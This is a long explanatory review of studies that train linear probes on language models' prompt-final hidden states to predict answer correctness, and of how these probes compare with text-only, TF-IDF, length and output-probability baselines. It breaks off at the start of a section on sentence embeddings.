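# Text and Output-Probability Baselines for Predicting Language Model Behavior from Hidden States

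## What is predicted, and the simpler predictors a probe has to beat

A language model computes a long series of numerical vectors as it processes a prompt, before it starts to write. A small classifier, called a probe, can use one of these vectors to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will answer a question correctly or refuse. When the probe predicts a wrong answer, a system can pass the question to a larger model or look the answer up. Some researchers also conclude from such predictions that the model holds an internal record of what it knows. But plenty of simpler methods also predict a model's behavior, some without using the model at all, so both the practical use and the conclusion depend on how the probe's score compares with theirs.

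### One question, from prompt to label

In a small example from *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, is asked who won the Best Actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony for *In the Heat of the Night*. The correct answer is Rod Steiger.

Software first wraps the question in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and splits the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector of 2,048 numbers, and the vectors pass through 28 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on the positions before it, and the layer updates the vector there. No position can draw on later text, so only the last position can draw on the whole prompt. The template ends every prompt with the same token, so the input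 vector at the last position is the same for every question. Any information about Oscars or 1968 that appears there in later layers has arrived through attention.

The prompt-final hidden state is the vector at that last position after a given layer, before the model has generated anything. Kazei saves 29 of them per question, one for the input and one for each layer. After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix to get one score for each of the roughly 152,000 tokens in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities, which are called the first-token distribution. In Kazei's set-up, the model then appends the most probable token to the text and repeats the process for up to 64 tokens, which on the Oscar question produces a confident answer naming the wrong actor.

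A judge compares the answer with the reference and labels it correct, wrong or refused. Of Kazei's 784 questions, Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly, got 402 wrong and refused 147, often mentioning its knowledge cutoff. The judge was also Qwen3-1.7B, in a separate call. A Gemini system with web search later regraded every answer and agreed with the judge on 87% of them, so the labels are slightly noisy, and that alone is reason to doubt differences of a point or two between predictors. Other studies use different targets. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) covers both single right-or-wrong labels and success rates, and *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts whether a model's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks will work.

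There are three reasons to read the hidden state at the end of the prompt rather than a few tokens later. Kazei points out that this state summarizes the whole prompt and that, at the final layer, it is one matrix multiplication away from the first answer token. Anything a linear classifier can read there is therefore also available to the model's own output step. The third reason, which matters most for comparisons in this field, is that once the model has begun to answer, its hidden states also reflect the words it has already written. A probe on those later states mixes what the model could recall with the answer it has started to give.

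### The probe and its score

Write h for the hidden state. The usual probe is logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight for each coordinate of h, b is a single number, and w·h is the sum of each coordinate times its weight. When w·h + b is 0, p is 0.5, and when it is 2, p is about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b so that p is high for questions with a positive label and low for the rest, while the language model stays fixed. A probe of this kind has d + 1 parameters for a hidden state with d coordinates (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026, *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*).

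For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe has 2,049 parameters, well over twice the number of questions in Kazei's set, so it can fit its training examples by chance. Kazei therefore compresses each state to its 16 main directions of variation before fitting the probe. The probe still has the form w·h + b, but it has far less room to overfit. He fits one probe per layer, scores it on questions held out from training, and reports the best layer. As he notes, picking the best of 29 layers slightly inflates the probe's score even when the states contain no signal.

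Most of the studies score predictors by AUROC, the fraction of correct-wrong pairs in which the question the model answers correctly gets the higher score. For example, a probe might score six questions, of which the model will answer two correctly and four wrongly. The two correct ones get 0.8 and 0.4, and the wrong ones get 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 pairs. The question at 0.8 ranks above all four wrong ones, and the question at 0.4 ranks above three, so 7 of the 8 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.875. A tie counts as half a pair, so a predictor that gives every question the same score has an AUROC of 0.5.

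Plain accuracy would give that constant predictor a higher score. Always saying "wrong" is right on four of the six questions, and always saying "not correct" is right on 70% of Kazei's set. AUROC removes that advantage and needs no cutoff between "yes" and "no". It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all six still gives 0.875. A predictor can therefore have a high AUROC even when its probabilities are far off.

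### The rival predictors

One could also make a forecast for the same question at several other points. Some predictors use only the prompt, some use what the model computes from it, and others use the answer once the model has produced it.

| Predictor | What it sees | Needs labels? | Available | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model's hidden state at the last prompt position | Yes | Before the answer | One forward pass over the prompt, no generated tokens |
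| Text-only baseline | The prompt's words, or features such as its length | Yes | Before the answer | No pass through any language model |
| Sentence embedding | A vector for the prompt from a separate embedding model | Yes | Before the answer | One pass through the embedding model |
| External probe | Another language model's hidden state for the same prompt | Yes | Before the answer | One pass through the other model |
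| First-token probabilities | The model's distribution over its first answer token | No | Before the answer | The same single pass that the probe uses |
| Stated confidence, asked first | The model's reply when asked whether it knows the answer | No | Before the answer | One extra prompt and a few generated tokens |
| Answer-token probabilities | The probability of each token in the answer | No | After the answer | One full answer |
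| P(True) | A proposed answer and the model's verdict on it | No | After the answer | One full answer and one further pass |
| Stated confidence, asked afterwards | The answer and a rating the model gives it | No | After the answer | One full answer and a few more tokens |
| Sampling agreement | Several answers to the same prompt | No | After the answers | Several full answers |

The "no" entries under labels apply only to ranking questions, which is all that AUROC measures. Turning a ranking into a decision still requires some labeled answers to set a cutoff. The table also leaves out a one-time step for the probe and the text classifiers. Before they can be trained, the model has to answer a training set in full and somebody has to grade the answers.

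The compute needed at run time depends on the design. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) prompts the model to return only "Yes" if it knows the answer and is sure, and "No" otherwise, which takes about as little compute as a question to the model can. The output-based baselines in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) generate up to 20 tokens to average the uncertainty over an answer, and draw three random samples to compare with the model's most likely answer, so measuring agreement takes four generations per question. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library of uncertainty methods, rates the compute needed for P(True) as medium and for semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, as high. Its follow-up, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with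 LM-Polygraph* (2024), lists repeated inference among the factors that make a method less suitable for practical use.

Predictors also differ in how much access to the model they need, and papers label that access inconsistently. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) follows a three-way division: black-box methods use only the generated text, gray-box methods also use token probabilities, and white-box methods use hidden states. *LM-Polygraph* has only two classes and classifies any method that needs token probabilities as white-box, so a "white-box baseline" in one study may not use hidden states at all.

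Papers on "hidden states" differ in whether they read the states before or after the model starts answering, and this difference needs the most care when interpreting results. Mrykhin and Malykh test the same kind of probe before generation, a setting they call "to-be-generated", and again on a state from near the end of the finished answer. Li and colleagues, who mainly study how much hidden states add to a combined set of other signals, read them at the tokens of the answer. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, use "prediction" only for the early setting and "detection" for the late one. They prefer the early setting for studying a model's awareness of its own knowledge, because a classifier given both question and answer may be doing reading comprehension. As a rule for practice, this seems only partly right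 to me, because a late predictor can be the better choice if the answer exists anyway. For the narrower question of what the state at the end of the prompt contains, though, a late predictor has extra evidence, and a less accurate probe on the prompt may still be useful because it takes less compute.

### No more information than the prompt

With the weights fixed, the hidden state is a deterministic function of the prompt, h = f(x), where x is the prompt and f is the model up to the chosen layer. The same prompt always gives the same vector. *Before the Choice* (2026), which reads a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model just before its answer, includes 20 bit-for-bit replays in each capture to check this.

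A limit follows. Take any rule that predicts the behavior Y from h. Someone who has only the prompt can compute f(x) and then apply the same rule, so the best possible predictor from the prompt is at least as good as the best possible predictor from the hidden state. In the notation of information theory, where I(Y; x) measures how much x reduces uncertainty about Y,

I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; x)

According to the data-processing inequality, processing can make data easier to handle but cannot create information (*Divergence, Entropy, Information*, 2017). Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues applied this to probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They showed that the vectors from BERT, an earlier language model, contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does, provided that different sentences never produce the same vectors.

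Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this proviso almost surely holds for standard models of the type used in today's text generators, so different prompts give different final states at the last position. They argue that the network is a smooth function of its parameters, so the parameter settings at which two prompts give the same state form a set of measure zero, and that ordinary training does not move a model into that set. They also found no such collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. The proof does not cover quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory, and Li and colleagues ran their models in 8-bit form. Even then, two vectors would have to agree in every one of thousands of coordinates to collide. In principle, then, the hidden state contains exactly the same information as the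 prompt, and the inequality becomes an equality.

So why would anyone expect a probe to beat a classifier that reads the text? Because real classifiers are limited. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It holds the same information as the plain text, and to a reader who cannot break the code it is worthless. They define the usable information that X carries about Y for a given family V of predictors as

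I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The first term is the lowest average prediction loss that any function in V can reach without seeing X, and the second is the lowest it can reach with X. If V contains every possible function, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only logistic regressions, processing X can increase the difference, as decryption does. A language model's layers may process a question in a similar way. Whether the model will recall who won in 1968 is a very complicated function of the question's words, but it may be close to a linear function of the state at layer 18. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that learning from embeddings is easier than learning from short word sequences, although the embeddings contain no new information.

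Pimentel and colleagues also trained classifiers to label parts of speech in eleven languages, once from BERT's vectors and once from fastText, which assigns each word a fixed vector whatever the context. BERT did better in only five languages, and in Turkish it did 4.2% worse. BERT's vector can't contain less information than fastText's, because it determines the word, and the word determines its fastText vector. The shortfall came from the limited training data. A trained classifier's score always depends on both the information in its input and how easily the classifier can learn to use it. A probe that beats word counts on a few hundred questions therefore shows that the hidden state is easier to learn from at that sample size, but a stronger text classifier with more examples might close the gap.

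### Question-side and model-side information

Convenience matters, but so does whether the information a probe extracts depends on the particular model. A probe could score well because the hidden state encodes the question's topic and questions on that topic are hard for everybody. Any competent reader could get that information from the prompt.

Seo and colleagues separate the two sources. Question-side information is what different models could share about a question, such as its subject or format. For the Oscar question, it includes the fact that the prompt asks who won a film award more than half a century ago. Model-side information is about the model that has to answer, in this case whether Qwen3-1.7B can retrieve Steiger's name from its weights. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction between "public" and "private" parts of a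 hidden state.

With the weights fixed, whether the model can retrieve the name is also a function of the prompt, so by the data-processing argument, "model-side" cannot mean information that the prompt lacks. But working out model-side information requires either the weights or a very large number of the model's graded answers. Replacing the model can change the model-side fact but not the question-side facts, and comparisons between a model's self-probe and an external probe rely on this difference.

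The border is less clear than the definitions suggest. A text classifier trained on one model's graded answers can learn that this model does badly on history, which is surely a fact about the model. Seo and colleagues still count it as question-side, because the classifier applies it by recognizing the topic. The choice is defensible because such a classifier gives all history questions roughly the same low score and cannot pick out the ones the model can answer correctly. Picking those out is what people usually mean when they say that a model "knows what it knows".

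### The 2022 precedent: P(IK)

That phrase goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an Anthropic study by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). Its largest model, with 52 billion parameters, is long out of date, but later work adopted its formulation of the problem. The team trained models to output P(IK), for "I know", which is the probability of answering a given question correctly, estimated without seeing a proposed answer.

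For each question, they sampled 30 answers and graded them. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question entered the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They added a small output layer to the model, read it at the last token of the question, and trained the whole model along with it. Training the whole model is the main difference from a modern probe. Their result shows what a model can be trained to predict about its own answers, but a frozen hidden state may not already contain as much in readable form. A high success rate also doesn't always mean that the model knows the answer. Owain Evans gave them the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100, which a random guess gets right about three times in four.

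On held-out questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864. When trained only on trivia, it generalized well to arithmetic (0.928) but poorly to a task of predicting the missing last word of a passage (0.606). Training on that task as well raised its score there to 0.853. P(IK) also changed with context. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%, but it rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question.

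Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the model might be learning "how hard is this question in general?" rather than whether it knew the answer itself. To test this, they took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training data, and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly (650 for A and 826 for B). Each model's average P(IK) was about six percentage points higher on the questions only it got right than on those only the other did: 0.463 against 0.408 for A, and 0.477 against 0.409 for B.

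They also trained each model on the other's labels. Predictors of B's successes reached an AUROC of 0.872 when trained from B and 0.846 when trained from A, while predictors of A's successes reached 0.863 from either model. Two models are too few to tell whether B was the better starting point in general and A's advantage on its own labels offset this, or whether A had no such advantage.

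## Classifiers trained on the words of the prompt

Text-only baselines, which use only the prompt, vary widely in strength, and so does the probe's lead over them. On Kazei's 784 questions, the best probe is 82.4% accurate at predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B will answer correctly. That is 12.4 percentage points better than always predicting "not correct", but only 2.4 points better than the strongest of four baselines that don't use the hidden state.

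### From a constant guess to word counts

The weakest baseline always predicts the more common label. Any comparison of accuracies should include it, because a trained classifier can do worse. For Llama 3.2 3B, another small model in Kazei's study, always predicting "correct" is right on 80.7% of the questions about events before the training cutoff, while the best classifier that doesn't use hidden states is right on 79.4%.

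The next simplest baseline is prompt length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues) counts the words in each problem, and *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco) counts the tokens. A logistic regression on this number can learn only whether the success rate rises or falls with prompt length, and how steeply. It usually beats chance because long problems often have more conditions to satisfy.

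Engineered features are other quantities a researcher thinks might matter. Kazei uses eight: the number of characters, words, capitalized words, digits and commas; whether the prompt mentions a year; which year it mentions; and whether it ends in a question mark. The year is particularly informative, since a model can't have learned about events after its training data ends.

TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) leaves the choice of features to the data. It turns each prompt into a list of numbers, one for every word in the training set. In its simplest form, the number for a word is its count in the prompt multiplied by

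idf = ln(N / n)

where N is the number of training prompts and n is the number that contain the word. With four prompts, a word that occurs in all of them gets ln(4/4) = 0, a word in two of them gets ln(4/2) = 0.69, and a word in only one gets ln(4/1) = 1.39.

| Prompt | who | directed | Jaws | Alien | won | the | 1968 | 2025 | Oscar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed Jaws? | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
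| Who directed Alien? | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Who won the 1968 Oscar? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Who won the 2025 Oscar? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

A logistic regression then learns one weight per column. If the model under study answers the first three questions correctly and the last one wrongly, "2025" gets a negative weight, and a new question about the 2025 Booker Prize gets a low score. The classifier ignores "Booker", which was not in the training prompts. "1931" and "1954" were not in them either, so it gives "Who won the 1931 Oscar?" and "Who won the 1954 Oscar?" identical scores. It can learn that a model does badly on Oscar questions, but it can't predict which of these two the model will answer correctly. It also ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "Did Jaws outsell Alien?" from "Did Alien outsell Jaws?"

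Researchers compute these vectors in different ways. Kazei also counts pairs of adjacent words, which recovers a little of the word order. Kazei then drops any term that occurs in only one training question, which removes many of the names that a particular fact depends on. Lugoloobi and colleagues reduce words to their dictionary forms and drop very common ones such as "the". Standard software also adds small constants to the formula and rescales each vector, so real values differ somewhat from those in the table.

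The strongest baselines add labels that a person has assigned to the question. Kazei adds the subject area, then a category for how likely the model is to know the answer. The category comes from an annotator's judgment of difficulty, so a baseline that includes it is no longer really text-only. It is also a stricter test, because the probe has to detect something about the individual question beyond its rough difficulty.

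Most of a probe's advantage over a baseline can disappear when the baseline includes a good measure of difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested a 2.6-billion-parameter model on synthetic logic questions, where the number of proof steps indicates difficulty. A probe on hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, rather than from the end of the prompt, had an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the probabilities of those tokens. But on 1,164 further questions with deeper proofs, the token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states. Adding the hidden states to that baseline raised its AUROC by about 0.05, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

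### ConfabQA: too recent or merely unknown

Researchers often collect wrong answers by asking a model about events after its training cutoff. If the rest of the set consists of easy questions about older events, "correct" and "before the cutoff" become nearly the same label, and a probe can score well by detecting that the prompt mentions 2025. Kazei designed ConfabQA, the set of 784 questions, to separate correctness from date. It has 143 well-known questions from before the cutoff, 488 questions from after it, and 153 obscure ones from before it, such as the question about the 1968 Oscar. The answers to the obscure questions were probably in the training data, but the model often fails to produce them. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 19% of the post-cutoff ones.

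Of the post-cutoff questions, 107 have recorded answer dates before the stated cutoff. Still, the design lets researchers test a probe on pre-cutoff questions alone, and then on obscure ones alone. The table gives accuracies in percent for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Predictor of a correct answer | All 784 questions | 296 pre-cutoff | 153 obscure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | 70.0 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| TF-IDF | 76.7 | 79.7 | 75.2 |
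| Engineered features | 77.3 | 81.1 | 83.0 |
| Engineered features and subject area | 77.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| The same and difficulty category | 80.0 | 81.8 | 81.1 |
| Probe, best layer | 82.4 | 84.8 | 80.5 |
| Probe minus strongest baseline | +2.4 | +3.0 | −2.5 |

On pre-cutoff questions, the probe beats the majority-class baseline by 32 points, but it beats a classifier with eight surface features by only a few points. On the obscure questions, that classifier beats the probe. None of the three margins in the last row is larger than the typical variation between test folds, which is 3 to 6 points. Kazei repeated the comparison on 30 random subsamples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The average margins were +4.3, +1.3 and +1.0 points, and only the first stayed above zero in every subsample.

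Near-duplicate questions and label errors could have biased these margins. ConfabQA fills in templates such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in {year}?", so near-copies of a question can land in both the training and test sets. Kazei expects this to help the text classifiers at least as much as the probe. Label errors may have reduced the probe's measured lead. When he replaced the small model's grades with those from the Gemini system with web search, the probe's margin over TF-IDF rose from 6.0 to 9.8 points.

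With only this model, one might conclude that the hidden states of small models add next to nothing about correctness. Llama 3.2 3B gave a very different result on two other sets: TriviaQA and PopQA, whose questions come from templates filled with facts from Wikidata. In samples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, its probe beat the strongest baseline by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA. The margins for Qwen3-1.7B were 4.4 and 9.6. (On ConfabQA, Llama's margin was small too, because it answered 81% of pre-cutoff questions correctly and almost no post-cutoff ones. For this model, the date alone still nearly determines the label.)

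Some of Llama's margin could come from refusals. Llama refused to answer 63% of the PopQA questions, and a refusal counts as "not correct", so a probe might predict refusals rather than whether the model knows the answer. Kazei dropped the refusals and refitted everything. The accuracies below, in percent, are only for questions the models tried to answer.

| Questions | Model | Probe | Strongest baseline | Margin |
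|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 79.2 | 75.9 | +3.3 |
| PopQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 82.4 | 61.6 | +20.8 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 69.4 | 60.0 | +9.4 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 74.2 | 56.5 | +17.7 |

Most of Llama's margin remains. Kazei concludes that Llama's hidden state is richer in information about correctness, and says that a weaker baseline does not explain the difference between the models. But his own figures suggest that the weaker baseline explains most of the difference on PopQA, where Llama's probe is only 3 points more accurate than Qwen3-1.7B's and its text baseline is 14 points less accurate. The wording of a PopQA question reveals a good deal about whether Qwen3-1.7B will get it right and rather little about whether Llama will. Llama's classifiers also had fewer questions to learn from, but that can't fully explain its large margin, because Qwen3-4B had about as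 few and its margin was only 5.8 points. On TriviaQA, the probe and the baseline contribute more equally to the difference. Llama's probe picks up something these baselines miss, but a 25-point margin against a 4-point one does not mean that its hidden state is six times as informative.

Kazei suggests that the difference comes from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Llama 3's developers looked for questions that the model answered confidently and wrongly, and trained it to refuse them. He thinks a model can learn this only if it internally distinguishes facts it can recall from facts it can't. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. Model size is unlikely to be the explanation, since Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B. Llama's probe also transferred better between question sets. When Kazei trained it on one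 of the three sets and tested it on another, it kept 81% of its margin over the majority-class baseline on average, while the probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B fell below that baseline.

The explanation is plausible but untested. Llama and Qwen also differ in architecture and pretraining data, and a developer may use a training step without describing it. As Kazei says, a proper test would give one base model two kinds of post-training. Lugoloobi and colleagues came closest to this when they probed four versions of Qwen2.5-7B on competition math problems. The AUROC was 0.77 for the base model, 0.84 for the general assistant, 0.85 for the math version and 0.74 for a version trained to reason at length. Post-training clearly changes how well a probe works, but the four versions also solve different problems, so each probe had different labels to predict. None of the versions had the specific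 training step that Kazei has in mind.

### Math and code

Lugoloobi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of probes with TF-IDF and length. Their math problems came from MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (grade-school word problems), and the 2025 AIME (a hard contest for secondary-school students), and their programming problems came from LiveCodeBench. They used three yes-or-no labels for whether the model solved a problem. For "greedy", the model answers once, always choosing the most probable token, and that answer must be right. For "majority of 5", the most common of five sampled answers must be right, and for "any of 5", at least one of the five must be right. They used separate validation data to choose the probe's layer and its position among the last few tokens of the chat template. The table gives AUROC, with math scores averaged over the three test sets.

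| Task and label | Model | Probe | TF-IDF | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, greedy | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Math, greedy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Math, greedy | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Math, majority of 5 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Math, majority of 5 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Math, majority of 5 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
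| Math, majority of 5 | GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Math, majority of 5 | GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Math, majority of 5 | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Code, any of 5 | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Code, any of 5 | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Code, any of 5 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

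On math, the probe beats TF-IDF in every row, by 0.05 to 0.20. On code, its lead is much smaller, and TF-IDF is slightly ahead for the DeepSeek model. TF-IDF scores high on code, though with 341 test problems, a difference of 0.02 is weak evidence that either method is better.

The math averages give the 30 AIME problems the same weight as the 5,000 MATH problems. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only two of the 30, which leaves 2 × 28 = 56 pairs of a solved and an unsolved problem. The probe's AUROC of 0.911 on AIME corresponds to 51 pairs in the right order, and TF-IDF's 0.589 to 33, so the difference depends entirely on where each method ranked the two solved problems. On the larger sets, the probe scored 0.84 against 0.76 for TF-IDF on MATH, and 0.76 against 0.58 on GSM8K. The probe is still clearly better, but its lead on MATH is much smaller than the averages of 0.84 and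 0.64 suggest.

The probe lost to length only for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, by 0.68 to 0.73, and this may be a mistake in the paper's main table. The table lists an average length score of 0.61 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but the appendix gives 0.70, 0.83 and 0.66 on the three test sets with greedy answers, which average 0.73. The other length averages that can be checked against the appendix match the main table to within rounding. Perhaps the length entries for the two 1.5B models were swapped. If so, the probe beat length for both, by 0.84 to 0.73 for the math model and by 0.68 to 0.61 for the general-purpose one. The general-purpose model's average is hard to interpret anyway, because the model solved none of the AIME problems with greedy answers, and AUROC is undefined without a solved problem.

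GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, can be set to reason more or less before it answers. As the effort rises from low to high, the model solves more problems, but the probe's average AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.64. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning makes success harder to predict with a linear probe on the hidden state before generation. However, about four fifths of the fall comes from AIME, where the model failed only two problems at high effort. On MATH, the probe's AUROC was 0.85 at low effort and 0.86 at high. They also found that a small neural network did better than the linear probe at high effort, with an AUROC of 0.76, but this advantage also came from the two AIME failures, and the network did worse than the probe on MATH and GSM8K.

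A set of 2,975 problems from the AMC, another school contest, provides better evidence of a decline. These problems are not included in the averages. As effort rose, the probe's score on them fell from 0.79 to 0.69, and TF-IDF's fell from 0.69 to 0.63. Since both declined, the cause is probably not confined to the hidden state. At high effort the model solves 84% of these problems, up from 60%, and its remaining failures may depend more on what happens during a long chain of reasoning than on anything visible in the question.

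The AMC problems also have difficulty scores estimated from the results of human students. Probes trained to predict these scores reached rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), and TF-IDF reached 0.72 to 0.74. For the model's own success rate, the correlations were only 0.40 to 0.64 for the probe and 0.25 to 0.47 for TF-IDF. So general difficulty, which is question-side information, is easier to read from these states than the model's own chance of success. But the success-rate probe recovers more than human difficulty, since at all three levels of effort its predictions separated the problems GPT-OSS solved from those it failed better than the human scores did.

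### Taking length out of the hidden state

Instead of comparing a probe with a length baseline, one can try to remove length from the hidden state and see how much of the probe's score remains. Di Cicco did this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, of which the model solved 40% at the first attempt. For each of the 2,560 coordinates of the hidden state, he fitted a straight line that predicts the coordinate from the number of tokens L in the prompt, and kept only the error:

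r_j = h_j − (a_j + b_j L)

Here h_j is coordinate j, and a_j and b_j are the intercept and slope of its line. He estimated the lines on the training tasks only, applied them to the test tasks, and trained a new probe on the errors, or residuals. Over 50 random splits, the average AUROC was 0.881 for the original states and 0.842 for the residuals. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657.

Within the training data, the residuals have no linear relation to length, so neither does the weighted sum of them that a linear probe computes. The residuals can still depend on length nonlinearly. Suppose three prompts have 100, 200 and 300 tokens, and one coordinate takes the values 1, 0 and 1. The best straight line through these points is flat, so subtracting it shifts all three values equally, and the coordinate still separates the medium-length prompt from the other two. A probe could use this difference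 if the model did best on medium-length prompts.

Di Cicco checked for this by training three nonlinear models, which could have learned any such pattern, on length alone. None scored above 0.657, so whatever trace of length remains in the residuals can't account for a score of 0.842. The drop of 0.039 is harder to interpret because more difficult tasks may need longer descriptions. If they do, removing length also removes some information about difficulty.

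The larger gap in this test is that it removes only the effect of length. The residuals keep the topic, vocabulary and format of each task, except where these change in step with length. Di Cicco reports no baseline that uses the words themselves. On LiveCodeBench, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that length scored 0.59 to 0.64 for the three 3B and 7B models in the table, while TF-IDF scored 0.83 to 0.86, about as high as Di Cicco's probe on the residuals. Their models and labels were different, so TF-IDF might do worse on his tasks, but the result shows why a word-count baseline is needed. Controlling for length alone can miss nearly all of the information that the text carries about the labels. In an extreme case from *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), length predicts the labels of a 400-prompt test set with an AUROC of only 0.595, while word counts reach 0.993.

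### Where word counts fail

TF-IDF does badly when prompts with the same words can have different labels. Two studies tested probes in such cases and got opposite results. The labels in both studies describe the prompt rather than what the model will do, so the probes test how much of the prompt's meaning the model has computed by the last position.

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave a model the task of moving files, some of which were locked. The first message listed the state of every lock. Later messages recorded that a file's lock had been toggled but didn't give its new state, so the model had to keep track. The researchers then trained probes on the model's hidden states, and a classifier on TF-IDF features of the text, to predict whether each file was currently locked. For Qwen3-8B, the probes averaged a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on locked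 and unlocked cases) of 0.79, against 0.77 for TF-IDF. The probes' lead was 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 3.7. A rule that repeats the last lock state written in the text scored 0.76, and a program that replays the events scored 1.00.

To see what the classifiers had learned, Mouseli and Moayedi built 122 pairs of histories that differed in a single word. The file started locked in one history and unlocked in the other, and its lock was then toggled once in both. TF-IDF ordered every pair incorrectly. It adds up a fixed weight for each word, so "locked" raises the score whether or not a toggle comes later. The probes did better, but they ordered at most 51% of the pairs correctly, about what guessing would achieve. On pairs without a toggle, they were right 80% to 91% of the time at the layers tested. Apparently the model had not computed the new state by the end of the prompt,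 at least not in a form that a linear probe could read. Its behavior is consistent with this. When it had to act on the toggled pairs without reasoning first, it moved the file in 17 of the histories where the file was now locked and in only 4 of those where it was now unlocked.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) found that probes did much better than text classifiers. Their labels record whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. They trained probes for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,600 requests. The probes got all three labels right on 92% to 95% of 920 ordinary test requests, compared with 83% for a TF-IDF classifier and 86% for one that also used short strings of letters.

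A language model then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One states how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists and then asks for that number, although the title suggests a need to look up live inventory. The probes got all three labels right on 58% to 62% of these requests, and the two word-based classifiers on 39% and 36%. Where the misleading words concerned the need for processing, both word-based classifiers got that label right only 44% of the time, worse than a coin toss, so the wording had misled them, while the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was right 67% of the time.

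Choo and colleagues designed these requests to mislead methods that rely on single words, so the probes' wide margin over word counts was to be expected. The probes' scores also fell, which shows that the wording misled them too. A careful human reader could assign all three labels without knowing anything about the model. The probes did better than word counts because the model had already interpreted the sentence, which word counts cannot do. A text classifier that interprets sentences better might match the probes. In Kirin's logic experiment, a second language model, fine-tuned on the same text that the probed model had processed, predicted success across questions about as well as the probe on the hidden states.

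## Sentence embeddings and shortcuts in question sets

A TF-IDF classifier treats every word as unrelated to every other. Sentence embeddings remove this limit because a separate model converts the whole prompt into one vector, and prompts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If a language model does badly on questions about recent Nobel Prizes, a classifier trained on embeddings can also give a low score to a question about a recent Booker Prize, even if "Booker" never occurred in its training prompts.

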